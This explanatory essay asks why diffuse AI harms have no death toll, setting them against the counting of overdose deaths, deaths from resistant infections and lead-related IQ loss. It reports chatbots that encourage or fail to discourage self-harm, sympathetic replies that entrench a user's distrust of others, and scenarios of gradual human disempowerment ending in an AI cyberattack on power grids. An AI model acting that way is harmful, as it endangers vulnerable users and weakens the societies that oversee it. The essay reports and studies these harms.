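# Why diffuse AI harms have no death toll, and whether they could be counted as overdose deaths are

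## The argument and what a count of harm requires

Every month the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a count of drug overdose deaths, drawn from death certificates. In August 2026 it predicted a total of 67,798 deaths for the twelve months to March (CDC, 2026). No one publishes a comparable count of people whose judgement has weakened because they rely on artificial intelligence (AI), or of people who have become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Nor does anyone publish a measure of how much worse courts, schools or newsrooms work because they have handed tasks to AI systems. These harms are diffuse, meaning that they are spread thinly over many people or over time, and no single event marks them. Researchers disagree about how large they are.

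Overdoses, drug-resistant infections, lead poisoning and asbestos-related cancers are slow crises that governments eventually acted on. Many overdose deaths involve opioids, a family of pain-relieving and often addictive drugs that includes prescription painkillers, heroin and fentanyl. Drug-resistant infections come from microbes that survive the medicines meant to kill them, and each use of those medicines gives the resistant microbes an advantage. Lead, a metal that manufacturers once added to petrol and paint, damages the brains of children who take it in. Asbestos, a mineral fibre that builders used for insulation, causes cancers that appear decades after a worker has breathed it in.

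These harms have little in common medically, but each built up over many years through products that people had good reasons to use, and no single doctor or family could see how many people were affected. An overdose death is sudden, but the overdose crisis was slow because the deaths came one at a time in different towns. Officials learned the size of each problem from records, using death certificates for overdoses, hospital and laboratory data for resistant infections, and exposure measurements for lead and asbestos.

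### The argument in four steps

That history suggests an argument about AI:

1. Governments eventually acted on some slow crises.
2. They acted partly because someone had counted the harm and attributed it to a cause.
3. Diffuse AI harms lack what a count needs.
4. So no toll will force governments to act on diffuse AI harms.

Step 4 follows from step 3, since a toll that does not exist cannot force action. The larger worry behind step 4 is that no action will come at all. That would require a stronger version of step 2, in which governments would have done nothing about the older crises without the count. Lawsuits or journalism may have mattered as much as the count, and only the history of those crises can show whether they did.

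Step 3 conflates three claims. The strongest is that nobody can ever count diffuse AI harms, because weakened judgement or a degraded institution gives an observer nothing to count. A sound count of even one such harm would refute this as a general claim, though it might still be true of particular harms.

A milder claim is that nobody counts these harms yet. The best evidence for it comes from *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Parikh, McCormick and colleagues propose studying AI much as researchers study air pollution. They found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes. Surveys do show who uses AI. In one sample of 1,163 American adults, 57% used generative AI (systems that produce text or images) for at least one personal purpose, but what happened to their health afterwards is unknown. AI companies hold detailed logs of use,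 but the logs cover only users, and Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone. If the milder claim is right, money, surveys and access to company data could provide the missing evidence.

A count may also come too late to be useful. A tally of cancer deaths from asbestos, for example, reflects conditions in the workplaces of an earlier generation. AI adds another source of delay because the product keeps changing. Parikh and colleagues point out that the most rigorous experiments tested models that newer ones have since overtaken. How much the delay matters depends on whether people can recover what they lost, which probably differs between a student's essay-writing and a country's courts.

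### What a count needs

A usable count has five requirements. The table shows how they apply to a town that wants to know whether its new dog park has led to more bites, and to CDC's monthly overdose report, *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts*.

| Requirement | The town's dog bites | The overdose count |
|---|---|---|
| A unit of harm | One bite that breaks the skin | One death |
| Someone who records it | The nurse who dresses the wound | The official who certifies the death, and the state office that registers it |
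| A rule for attributing it to a cause | The patient saw a dog from the park do it | A fixed list of cause-of-death codes for drug poisoning |
| A baseline to compare with | Bites in the years before the park opened | The same twelve months one year earlier |
| Regular publication | A notice in the library every spring | A monthly update |

The baseline is an estimate of the counterfactual, the level of an outcome that would have occurred without the suspected cause. Overdose deaths don't require this estimate, because no one would die of drug poisoning without drugs. CDC compares each year with the one before only to show whether deaths are rising or falling. A baseline for depression among chatbot users is much harder to estimate, because people became depressed long before chatbots existed.

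The first problem in counting AI harms is defining the unit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists two early obstacles to any system of harm reports: defining which events people should report, and paying for an institution to monitor and investigate them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) offer a template for the definition in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. A countable question must name who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as the harm, and over what period. "How many users lost some of their judgement last year?" doesn't name a countable event, because nobody has settled what counts as losing judgement.

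Even a well-defined harm can go unrecorded. The main public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news reports, and Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, record it and pass the record on; the database must then pick up the report and accept it as within scope. If half of all cases got through each filter, about one in 64 would reach the database. Slow, diffuse harms are less likely than most to get through. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes the same bias in its own data. Dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a reportable event, so the study's totals probably understate it.

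Reporting laws have a similar weakness. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used ten real and constructed cases to test criteria for escalating a report. They concluded that rules designed for discrete events, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, miss ongoing psychological harm across a whole population.

A total can mislead even where one exists, because it rises when journalists take more interest, when more people use AI, or when AI does more damage per use. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these causes for conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from roughly 2.4 million to 4 million,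 but their share of the conversations fell from about 60% to a third.

The estimate is rough because it extends OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and it counts conversations rather than injured people. But it quantifies something that the incident databases had captured in only a handful of cases, which is evidence against the claim that nobody could ever count such things.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adapts the disease surveillance methods that epidemiologists use to distinguish an outbreak from a steady background level of illness. These methods should work best for sudden surges, because a harm that grew slowly from the start could be mistaken for the background level.

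### Individual and statistical attribution

The rule that ties a harm to its cause can be individual or statistical. Individual attribution is a finding that a particular death or injury came from a particular thing, as when a plumber opens the ceiling and finds the pipe that made the stain. Statistical attribution is an estimate of how many cases in a population would not have occurred but for the cause, without identifying which ones. If a school usually has ten pupils absent on a Monday and has thirty absent after a weekend fair, the fair probably accounts for about twenty of the absences, but nobody can say which twenty.

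Overdose counts rest on individual attribution, one certificate at a time. Most diffuse AI harms would need the statistical kind. Its arithmetic is simple:

*excess cases = (rate with the exposure − rate the same people would have had without it) × number of people exposed*

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of teenagers who use a chatbot daily become depressed within a year, and that 4% of the same teenagers would have become depressed without it. Among a million such teenagers, 50,000 would become depressed, 10,000 of them because of the chatbot, but no doctor could tell which 10,000.

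The 4% is difficult to establish because nobody can observe it directly. Parikh and colleagues outline a study to estimate it. Researchers would follow 13- to 17-year-olds with no earlier diagnosis of depression for twelve months, track their chatbot use through self-reports and app logs, and look for new depression with a standard questionnaire or a clinical diagnosis. They would adjust for the teenagers' earlier mental health, social and economic background, social media use and friendships.

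The estimate could still be wrong for several reasons. Teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots, which would inflate it. Time spent with a chatbot also displaces other activities, and the effect of losing those is hard to separate from the effect of the chatbot. The chatbot itself may change between measurements. Non-users are not a clean comparison group either, because, as Parikh and colleagues stress, a person who has never opened a chatbot may still read a news feed that an algorithm arranges or have an insurance claim decided by AI. Epidemiologists have faced versions of most of these problems in studying diet and air pollution. So harms that a questionnaire can detect could probably be counted eventually, though they have not been yet.

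### Who argues along these lines, and who doubts it

Several authors defend parts of step 3, but none sets out all four steps as a single argument. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) come closest in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. In what they call the "Trajectory Neglect Thesis", they argue that people underestimate harms that depend on a long history of AI use, because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the user may find it harder to consider any other explanation. They offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens in every system.

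Li and colleagues give three causes for the neglect, which correspond fairly well to the requirements of a count. The first is low salience, since the harm has no striking moment or clear trace and so nobody records it. The second is attribution, which is hard because an isolated person may turn to an assistant for company, in which case the isolation came first. The third is measurement, which requires choices about outcome, duration and baseline that a test of single answers does not. They think these problems make accumulated harm more laborious to detect, but not impossible. They ask for long studies of real users, which puts them in the "not yet" camp.

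Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger brings it down. Most writing on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation could not recover, instead imagines one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. In her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, an unmistakable event comes only at the end, when an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents sets off the collapse after years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and job losses.

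Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects. She replies that the complexity is real and is a reason for better monitoring, by a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings. This explains why monitoring would be valuable but does not show that it would work. She grants that such systems still need significant development and that the early warning signs remain an open question.

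In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the harm as a loss of human influence. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well in large part because they depend on human work and participation. If AI replaces that participation, the dependence ends, and failures in one system spread to the others. This harm is awkward to count because the familiar statistics could look excellent throughout, with strong growth and low crime. Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures of their own, but they also warn of harms that people may not recognise in advance and may be unable to reverse. Their concern is mainly that a count would come too late. Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, borrows the term "slow violence" from writing on environmental justice to describe a gradual wearing-down of the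 ideas on which human rights rest, and it is hard even to imagine a unit for that harm.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues leave out society. Their scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any, such as protest or political conflict, that makes them better. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe is happening, as depositors do when a rumour alone causes a bank run. If so, people might act on AI without any count of its harms, and their response might even outpace the harm. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that economic pressure would spread into politics and culture and weaken the response.

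There may also be no toll because there is little harm to count. Li and colleagues cite a four-week randomised trial that compared different ways of interacting with a chatbot and found that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes it measured. Participants who used the chatbot more fared worse, but they chose how much to use it and may have been worse off to begin with. Li and colleagues also cite work which found that AI companions made people feel less lonely for a while. An accurate total would have to subtract such benefits.

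A missing count suggests that a harm is small only to the extent that someone would have counted a large one. If nobody keeps records, there will be no count whether the harm is large or trivial, so the lack of one is not evidence for either. A study that looked for harm and found none is stronger evidence. The four-week trial is some evidence against large, quick differences between chatbot styles. It is much weaker evidence about years of use, and weaker still about the difference between using a chatbot and not using one, because all the conditions it compared involved using a chatbot.

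## How overdose deaths and deaths from resistant infections are counted

Suppose a man in Ohio dies suddenly at home, and his sister finds him with a bag of white powder beside him. His family doctor cannot sign the death certificate, so the case goes to the local coroner or medical examiner. Investigators note the powder, any prescription bottles and whatever the sister knows about his drug use. A pathologist may perform an autopsy, and a laboratory tests his blood.

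Laboratory results provide good chemical evidence, but the official who certifies an overdose death still has to judge which drugs caused it. Someone who takes opioids every day can survive a dose that would kill a new user, and the blood may also contain an ordinary dose of a sedative that did no harm. CDC researchers defer to the official's judgement even when they have more information. For *Vital Signs*, a report on overdoses in the first half of 2019, they had a list of every drug detected in each body, but they treated a drug as involved only if the coroner or medical examiner had listed it as a cause of death.

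An investigation can take months. In the meantime the certifier may file the death certificate with the manner of death listed as "pending investigation". Once the results arrive, the certifier writes the cause in words, perhaps "acute fentanyl and cocaine toxicity", and marks the death as an accident. The state's registration office then sends the record to the National Center for Health Statistics, the part of CDC that compiles national figures.

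There the words become codes from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. Each death receives one underlying cause, the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to it. In a drug poisoning, the code for the underlying cause shows whether the death was an accident, a suicide or a homicide. A second set of codes, beginning with T, identifies the drugs.

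| What the code records | ICD-10 code |
|---|---|
| Underlying cause: accidental drug poisoning | X40–X44 |
| Underlying cause: suicide by drug poisoning | X60–X64 |
| Underlying cause: homicide by drug poisoning | X85 |
| Underlying cause: drug poisoning, intent undetermined | Y10–Y14 |
| Drug: heroin | T40.1 |
| Drug: natural and semisynthetic opioids, such as morphine and oxycodone | T40.2 |
| Drug: methadone | T40.3 |
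| Drug: other synthetic opioids, such as fentanyl | T40.4 |
| Drug: cocaine | T40.5 |
| Drug: stimulants such as methamphetamine | T43.6 |

The national total is the number of deaths with any of the four kinds of underlying cause. It therefore stays the same if a certifier mistakes a suicide for an accident, which is useful because intent is often hard to establish. The figures for separate drugs use T codes, and one death can count in several of them. The man in Ohio adds one death to the national total, one to the figure for synthetic opioids and one to the figure for cocaine. *What Your Death Certificate Says About You May Be Wrong*, a critical review of CDC's methods, warns about this overlap. Adding up the figures for separate drugs gives a number higher than the number of people who died.

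The count is very good, but the codes also limit it to deaths from drug poisoning, which are only part of the harm drugs cause. It leaves out someone who dies of a heart infection after years of injecting heroin, and people who are addicted but still alive.

A change in how deaths are coded can look like a change in how many people died. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) includes a long-run chart in which the death rate rises from 3.5 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 6 in 1999. Between those years, American statisticians switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. The switch probably caused most of the jump, since a real rise of 70% in one year would have been extraordinary.

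### Correcting for delay

CDC publishes each monthly figure about four months after the period it covers. Until early 2022 it waited six months. Each figure is a twelve-month total, which removes seasonal swings but also means one very bad month changes it only slightly.

After four months some death certificates are still pending, so the raw count is too low. When CDC checked the last quarter of 2015, the provisional count of overdose deaths was about 5% below the final count in states where fewer than 1% of records were pending. It could be as much as 30% below in states with more pending records.

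Statisticians correct for this with a multiplier. They compare old provisional counts with the final counts for the same periods, and if the provisional counts included 90% of the deaths, they multiply the new count by about 1.1. The multiplier depends on the month and on the share of records still pending. CDC publishes both the reported count and the corrected one, which it calls the predicted count. It cautions that only the final data can confirm a fall in deaths, because a state that starts sending records more slowly may appear to have fewer overdoses.

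The correction is now small. For 2025, Becker's Behavioral Health's *US drug overdose deaths drop for 3rd consecutive year* gives a reported count of 68,632 deaths, and CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives a predicted count of 69,973, so the multiplier added 1,341 deaths, or about 2%. The predicted count fell 13.9% from 81,313 in 2024, and predicted deaths involving opioids fell from 55,296 to 44,564.

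Later figures are lower still. Dasgupta, who studies street drugs at the University of North Carolina, gives an estimate of 66,937 deaths for the twelve months to April 2026, 40.5% below the peak of 112,418 in the twelve months to August 2023. In November 2026 the White House said deaths had fallen about 41.5% from the peak, which would mean roughly 66,000 deaths a year.

The White House credited the decline to border security and action against drug gangs under President Trump. NPR's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026) used the same CDC data to show that deaths had been falling since 2023 and were already down by about a third when President Biden left office. Every death in the count has a date, which is enough to establish when the decline began but not why deaths fell. Dasgupta examines three possible reasons: changes in the drug supply, changes in how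 people use drugs, and the effect of treatment and other interventions.

The earlier rise poses the same difficulty. Dasgupta cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic and its restrictions may explain as much as 49% of the rise in overdose deaths in 2020. Nobody could identify those deaths from death certificates, because a certificate for a fentanyl overdose looks the same whether or not the person had lost a job in a lockdown. Researchers have to estimate how many people would have died of overdoses in 2020 without the pandemic. So even for overdoses, counting deaths by why people took a drug, rather than by which drug killed them, depends on statistical attribution.

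### Certificates that name no drug

If a certifier writes only "multiple drug intoxication", the coders can record an overdose but not an opioid overdose. CDC has estimated that 20% to 30% of certificates in drug-related deaths give an incomplete or imprecise cause, according to *What Your Death Certificate Says About You May Be Wrong*. These deaths are included in the overall total but missing from the figures for particular drugs, which officials need to know whether to worry about painkillers, heroin or fentanyl.

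How a death is recorded depends heavily on who investigates it. Medical examiners are appointed and are normally doctors, often with training in forensic pathology. Coroners are usually elected, and many states do not require them to have a medical degree. Some states use medical examiners, some use coroners and some use both. Offices also differ in how often they order autopsies and toxicology tests. According to *The Burden of Opioid-Related Mortality in the United States*, a study of fifteen years of death certificates, this variation probably makes the national opioid figures too low. If nobody orders a toxicology test, an opioid death may be attributed to something else and left out of both the opioid and overdose totals.

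Test results can also mislead, because the body turns heroin into morphine within minutes. A certifier who sees only morphine in the results may write "morphine", and the death is then counted under T40.2, together with deaths from prescription painkillers.

Several groups of researchers have tried to estimate how many opioid deaths are missed because the death certificate lists no specific drug. *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose* describes the simplest method, which Buchanich and colleagues used. For each state and year, they calculated what share of the accidental overdose deaths with a listed drug involved opioids. They then assumed that the same share applied to the deaths with no listed drug.

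In a hypothetical state with 1,000 accidental overdose deaths in a year, certifiers named a drug in 700 of them, and 490 of those, or 70%, involved an opioid. The method assigns 70% of the other 300 deaths to opioids, which adds 210 and brings the opioid total to 700. Buchanich and colleagues did this for the whole country and concluded that the official figures might have missed about 70,000 accidental opioid deaths between 1999 and 2015.

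The assumption may be wrong, because certifiers who leave out the drug could be working in places where people use different drugs, or could be more likely to leave it out when the case is complicated. Boslett, Denham and Hill (2020), in *Using contributing causes of death improves prediction of opioid involvement in unclassified drug overdoses in US death records*, used more of the information on each record. Of the 632,331 overdose deaths they studied from 1999 to 2016, 138,015 (about 22%) had no drug specified. They built statistical models that predicted whether an opioid was involved from the person's characteristics, the other conditions on the certificate and the county. They tested the models on deaths with a specified drug and applied the best one to the unclassified deaths.

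The model classified about 72% of the unspecified overdoses as opioid deaths. Adding these 99,160 deaths raises the official opioid count by roughly 28%. The lower estimate from Buchanich and colleagues is compatible with this one, since they counted only accidental overdoses and stopped a year earlier.

The economist Christopher Ruhm also used a statistical model, and estimated an opioid death rate of 12.46 per 100,000 people for 2015, 21% above the official 10.31. The gap was wider for prescription-type opioids. In Ruhm's *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012* (2016), they were involved in 54.3% of fatal drug poisonings in 2012 after adjustment, compared with 38.6% on the death certificates.

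All three methods assume that deaths with a named drug are a guide to deaths without one, so an error in that assumption would affect them all. They all indicate that the official count was too low, and by a broadly similar amount. Ruhm found that the adjustment varied widely from state to state, and CDC tells readers not to compare states on particular drugs. A state that trains its certifiers to name the drug will appear to have a worsening opioid problem even if nothing else changes.

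These corrections are statistical. Boslett and colleagues could estimate the probability that each unspecified death involved opioids, but they could not say for certain which 99,160 people had taken them. The official count showed a large and growing problem even though it missed perhaps a fifth of the opioid deaths.

### Why deaths from resistant infections need a model

A doctor who certifies a death from a bloodstream infection may name the microbe but often has no reason to add that it resisted antibiotics. ICD-10 has codes for resistance, U82 to U84, but coders may use them only alongside another diagnosis, so resistance can never be the underlying cause of a death in the statistics. Often the infection is not the underlying cause either. If a woman with leukaemia catches a resistant infection during chemotherapy and dies of it, the statistics will normally show a death from leukaemia.

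Better death certificates would solve only part of the problem. A laboratory can show that a microbe survives a particular drug, just as it can detect fentanyl in someone's blood. But many people recover from resistant infections, and many die of infections that the usual drugs can treat. To say that resistance killed the woman with leukaemia, someone has to judge whether she would have lived if the first antibiotic had worked.

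Doctors can make that judgement if they have the patient's full records. Baltas and colleagues did this for patients who had died in a London hospital, and attributed about 4% of the deaths to resistance. Deaths are attributed individually, as with overdoses, but this takes far more work. A reviewer has to consider which antibiotics the patient received, when an effective one was started and how ill the patient already was. Two careful reviewers may disagree about a frail person with several diseases. Results from one London hospital are also a poor guide to hospitals elsewhere, which have different patients and microbes.

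For the world as a whole, researchers rely on a model. The best-known figures come from an international group called the Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators, in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019*, which the medical journal *The Lancet* published in 2022. The group covered 204 countries and territories, 23 kinds of bacteria and 88 combinations of a bacterium and a drug. It built up its estimate in five stages:

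1. Estimate how many deaths involved an infection, including deaths for which the underlying cause was something else.
2. Divide those deaths by type of infection, such as pneumonia or infection of the bloodstream.
3. Divide each type by the bacterium responsible.
4. Estimate how often each bacterium resists each drug.
5. Estimate how much more likely patients are to die if their infection is resistant.

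The number from the fifth stage is a relative risk, which is the risk of death with a resistant infection divided by the risk with a treatable infection by the same bacterium. If 27 in every 200 patients with resistant infections die and 20 in every 200 with treatable infections die, the relative risk is 1.35.

The researchers drew on 471 million records and laboratory samples from hospitals, surveillance systems and published studies, but these came disproportionately from richer countries. Many poorer countries have few laboratories that can test for resistance, so the model relied on data from neighbouring countries and on general patterns to produce estimates for them. The researchers also lacked the data to estimate a separate relative risk for each country or age group, so they assumed that the risk for a given bacterium and drug was the same in all of them. That is a strong assumption,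 because a hospital with expensive reserve antibiotics can save patients whom a hospital without them cannot.

### Two counterfactuals and two totals

The Lancet group published two totals because there are two sensible ways to define what would have happened without resistance. In the first counterfactual, everyone who had a resistant infection has a treatable one instead. The group estimated that this would have avoided 1.27 million deaths in 2019, which it calls attributable deaths. In the second, those people have no infection at all, which gives an estimated 4.95 million associated deaths.

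Suppose the woman with leukaemia was so weak that even a treatable infection would have killed her. Her death would be associated with resistance, because she would have survived without any infection, but not attributable to it, because a working antibiotic would not have saved her.

Which total to use depends on the purpose. A health minister needs the attributable deaths to judge what new antibiotics could achieve, but has reason to look at the associated deaths when considering cleaner hospitals and vaccines, which prevent infections altogether. The associated total is almost four times the attributable one, yet headlines about how many people resistance "kills" rarely mention the counterfactual. The overdose count avoids this problem because it doesn't require estimating a counterfactual.

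Unlike a count of death certificates, the estimates also have uncertainty ranges, from 911,000 to 1.71 million for attributable deaths and from 3.62 million to 6.57 million for associated deaths. The central estimate of attributable deaths is about 2% of all deaths worldwide that year. The 4% in the London study is of the same order, which gives the estimate slight support, though people who die in a large hospital are not typical of everyone who dies.

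*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024) updated the figures, estimating 1.14 million attributable and 4.71 million associated deaths for 2021. The drop from the earlier figures for 2019 is not evidence of improvement, because the researchers had added data and re-estimated the whole series. In the new series, deaths from resistance among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, while deaths among people aged 70 and over rose by more than 80%. If current trends continue, the researchers expect 1.91 million attributable deaths in 2050.

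Death certificates alone could not have produced that last figure, but readers have to trust the model that did. Anyone who doubts an overdose figure can, in principle, check the certificates one by one, but there is no list of 1.14 million people to check.

### The attributable fraction

The step from a relative risk to a number of deaths is short. Write RR for the relative risk. If a resistant infection makes death RR times as likely, then only 1/RR of the deaths would have happened anyway with a treatable infection. The rest are due to resistance, and their share is the attributable fraction:

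*attributable fraction = 1 − 1/RR = (RR − 1)/RR*

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 patients in a country die with a resistant infection and that the relative risk is 1.35. The attributable fraction is 0.35/1.35, or about 0.259, so about 259 of the deaths are attributable to resistance. The other 741 patients would have died even if the antibiotics had worked.

This is the excess-cases formula from the previous section, rewritten to start from deaths instead of people exposed. The invented depression rates in that section, 5% with a chatbot and 4% without, give a relative risk of 1.25 and an attributable fraction of 20%, so 10,000 of the 50,000 cases are excess, as before.

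The Lancet totals fit the pattern too. Attributable deaths in 2019 were about 26% of associated deaths, and a single relative risk of roughly 1.35 would produce that share. The actual calculation used many relative risks, but 1.35 gives a fair idea of their typical size.

| Relative risk | Attributable deaths among 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91 |
| 1.2 | 167 |
| 1.35 | 259 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 5 | 800 |
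| 50 | 980 |

When the relative risk is low, a small error in it can greatly change the death count. If the true figure is 1.2 and researchers use 1.35, they will report 259 deaths instead of 167. The relative risk of a resistant infection is easy to get wrong because patients who catch one have often spent longer in hospital, have taken more antibiotics and are sicker than other patients. More of them would die even if every drug worked, so researchers who make only a crude comparison will attribute deaths caused by other illnesses to resistance.

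Researchers try to deal with this by comparing patients of similar age and health. But if they match patients by how ill they were on the third day of the infection, they remove part of the harm the study is meant to measure, because three days of an antibiotic that doesn't work will have made some of those patients very ill. It is usually better to match on health before the infection began, if anyone recorded it.

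### What a relative risk can say about one death

The table also shows why a large harm can be impossible to identify in any single case. With a relative risk of 1.35, about 26% of the deaths are attributable to resistance. If we pick one of the 1,000 patients and know nothing else about them, there is about a 26% chance that they would have survived without resistance, so it is more likely than not that they would have died anyway. The same holds for every relative risk below 2, because the attributable fraction is then below half. For this reason, some American courts have required a relative risk above 2 before accepting population studies as proof that a product injured a particular person.

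Resistance could therefore kill more than a million people a year even if the statistics alone did not make it the probable cause of any single death. At the other end of the table, a relative risk of 50 leaves little doubt about the cause of any one case, as with asbestos and cancer of the lining of the lungs.

This inference has limits because a relative risk is an average over many patients, and we usually know more about a particular patient than the average takes into account. If the records show that a healthy 30-year-old died after receiving three antibiotics that didn't work on the bacterium, and similar patients nearly always recover when the drugs work, then resistance very probably killed that patient, even though the average relative risk is 1.35. The London reviewers relied on this kind of evidence to attribute individual deaths to resistance.

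A second limit is that the formula counts extra deaths and ignores deaths that only came sooner. Suppose ten patients would have died of a treatable infection after three weeks, and the resistant form kills them in one. A study that counts deaths within thirty days will find ten deaths either way, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero, even though resistance took two weeks of life from each patient. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) explains that the share of cases in which a cause played some part can be much larger than the share that would not have occurred without it, and that ordinary population data reveal only the second.

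Benefits can hide harm in a similar way. If a medicine kills 30 people and saves 20 others, a study of everyone who took it will find 10 extra deaths. Ten is the right figure for deciding whether the medicine does more harm than good, but it understates how many people the medicine killed.

Officials certify overdose deaths case by case and add them up, whereas the toll of antibiotic resistance is an estimate that depends on knowing a relative risk. Researchers could work out that risk because hospital laboratories already test bacteria to choose a treatment, and so record which patients had a resistant infection and which had a treatable one. For most diffuse AI harms, nobody has yet established a relative risk. The study of teenagers and chatbots that Parikh and colleagues outlined could supply one for depression, provided the researchers could find out how much each teenager had used a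 chatbot.

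## How exposure records made harm without a death certificate countable

Lead is the closest precedent for counting a diffuse loss of mental ability. Doctors have recognised severe lead poisoning for centuries, because a large dose causes colic, brain damage and sometimes death. A smaller dose lowers a child's score on an intelligence test by a few points. No parent would notice that loss and no official would certify it, but researchers have estimated its total for the United States. They combined a physical measure of each child's dose, a standard intelligence test, a curve relating dose to score, and national surveys of exposure.

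### Lead in teeth and blood

Before 1970, excessive lead exposure was usually defined as 60 micrograms or more per decilitre of blood (µg/dL), a level that often came with obvious symptoms. To find out whether children below that level were healthy, researchers needed exposure records, which show how much of a suspected cause each person received. But children take in lead from dust, air, food and flaking paint, and nobody records the amounts.

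Baby teeth provided a substitute, because lead builds up in dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (Needleman and colleagues, 1979) compared 58 children who had a lot of lead in their dentine with 100 who had little. The high-lead children scored lower on a standard IQ test and on measures of attention and speech processing, and none of 39 other variables could explain the differences. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), an analysis for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), put the IQ gap at 4.5 points.

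Blood is easier to collect in a national survey than shed baby teeth, although it is a poorer guide to exposure over a whole childhood. From 1976, a federal health survey measured lead in the blood of a representative sample of Americans, and Schwartz and colleagues compared the results with the amount of lead going into petrol. Both rose in summer, when people drove more, and both fell over the late 1970s. On average, petrol was responsible for about half the lead in Americans' blood during that decade. Experiments gave a similar answer. Researchers altered the mix of lead isotopes in petrol so that they could distinguish petrol lead in people's blood from lead that came from paint or food cans.

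### From blood lead to IQ points

The next step was to estimate the dose-response relation, or how much an outcome changes with each added unit of exposure. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) pooled data on 1,333 children from seven studies in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia. Each study had followed children from birth or infancy, measured their blood lead several times and given them an IQ test, at most sites between about ages five and seven. The pooled analysis adjusted for study site, birth weight, the mother's IQ and education, and a score for how much stimulation the home provided.

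A straight line fitted the data poorly, because the first few micrograms seemed to do the most damage. The researchers therefore used the natural logarithm of blood lead, which gives this rule:

*IQ points lost = 2.70 × ln(higher blood lead ÷ lower blood lead)*

| Rise in blood lead (µg/dL) | IQ points lost | Points lost per µg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
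| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

White American children aged three to five had an average blood lead level of 14.9 µg/dL in the late 1970s, and Black children averaged 20.8, according to figures in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022). *Recent Developments in Low-Level Lead Exposure and Intellectual Impairment in Children* (Koller, Brown and colleagues, 2004) gives an average of about 3 in developed countries by 2004. Suppose a country has a million children who each have 3 µg/dL instead of the 15 they would have had. The ratio is 5, and its natural logarithm is 1.609. Under the rule, multiplying that by 2.70 gives about 4.3 IQ points per child, or 4.3 million points for the country.

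Children don't all have the same level, and because the curve bends, a calculation from the average can be wrong. Two children at 15 µg/dL have together lost 8.7 points compared with two at 3. If one is at 5 and the other at 25, their average is still 15, but their combined loss is only 7.1 points. A careful estimate therefore requires data on how exposure varies among children as well as the average.

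It also needs a baseline. The rule can't be applied to a child with no lead, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. At low lead levels the rule rests on few measurements, since only about 5% of the children in the pooled data had less than 2.4 µg/dL when they took the test. Taken literally, it implies that a fall from 3 to 1 µg/dL would save another 3 points per child, which would add greatly to the total.

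### The estimate of 824 million points

McFarland and colleagues applied this research to everyone living in the United States in 2015. They had blood lead measurements from 11,616 children aged one to five, taken between 1976 and 2016. There were no national measurements for 1940 to 1975, so for those years they used the federal Bureau of Mines' annual figures on leaded petrol use as an exposure record. They worked out how children's blood lead had followed petrol use from 1976 to 1993, then projected that relation backwards to estimate blood lead in the earlier years.

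The researchers then sorted each year's children into seven bands of blood lead and used the pooled analysis to assign an IQ loss to each band. They multiplied each loss by the number of people in the band, for a total of 824,097,690 IQ points, or an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, an average of 5.9 points.

The average is slightly too low because its denominator is the whole population of 318 million, while the estimates leave out anyone born before 1940. Dividing the loss by the about 301 million people in the seven bands gives an average of 2.7.

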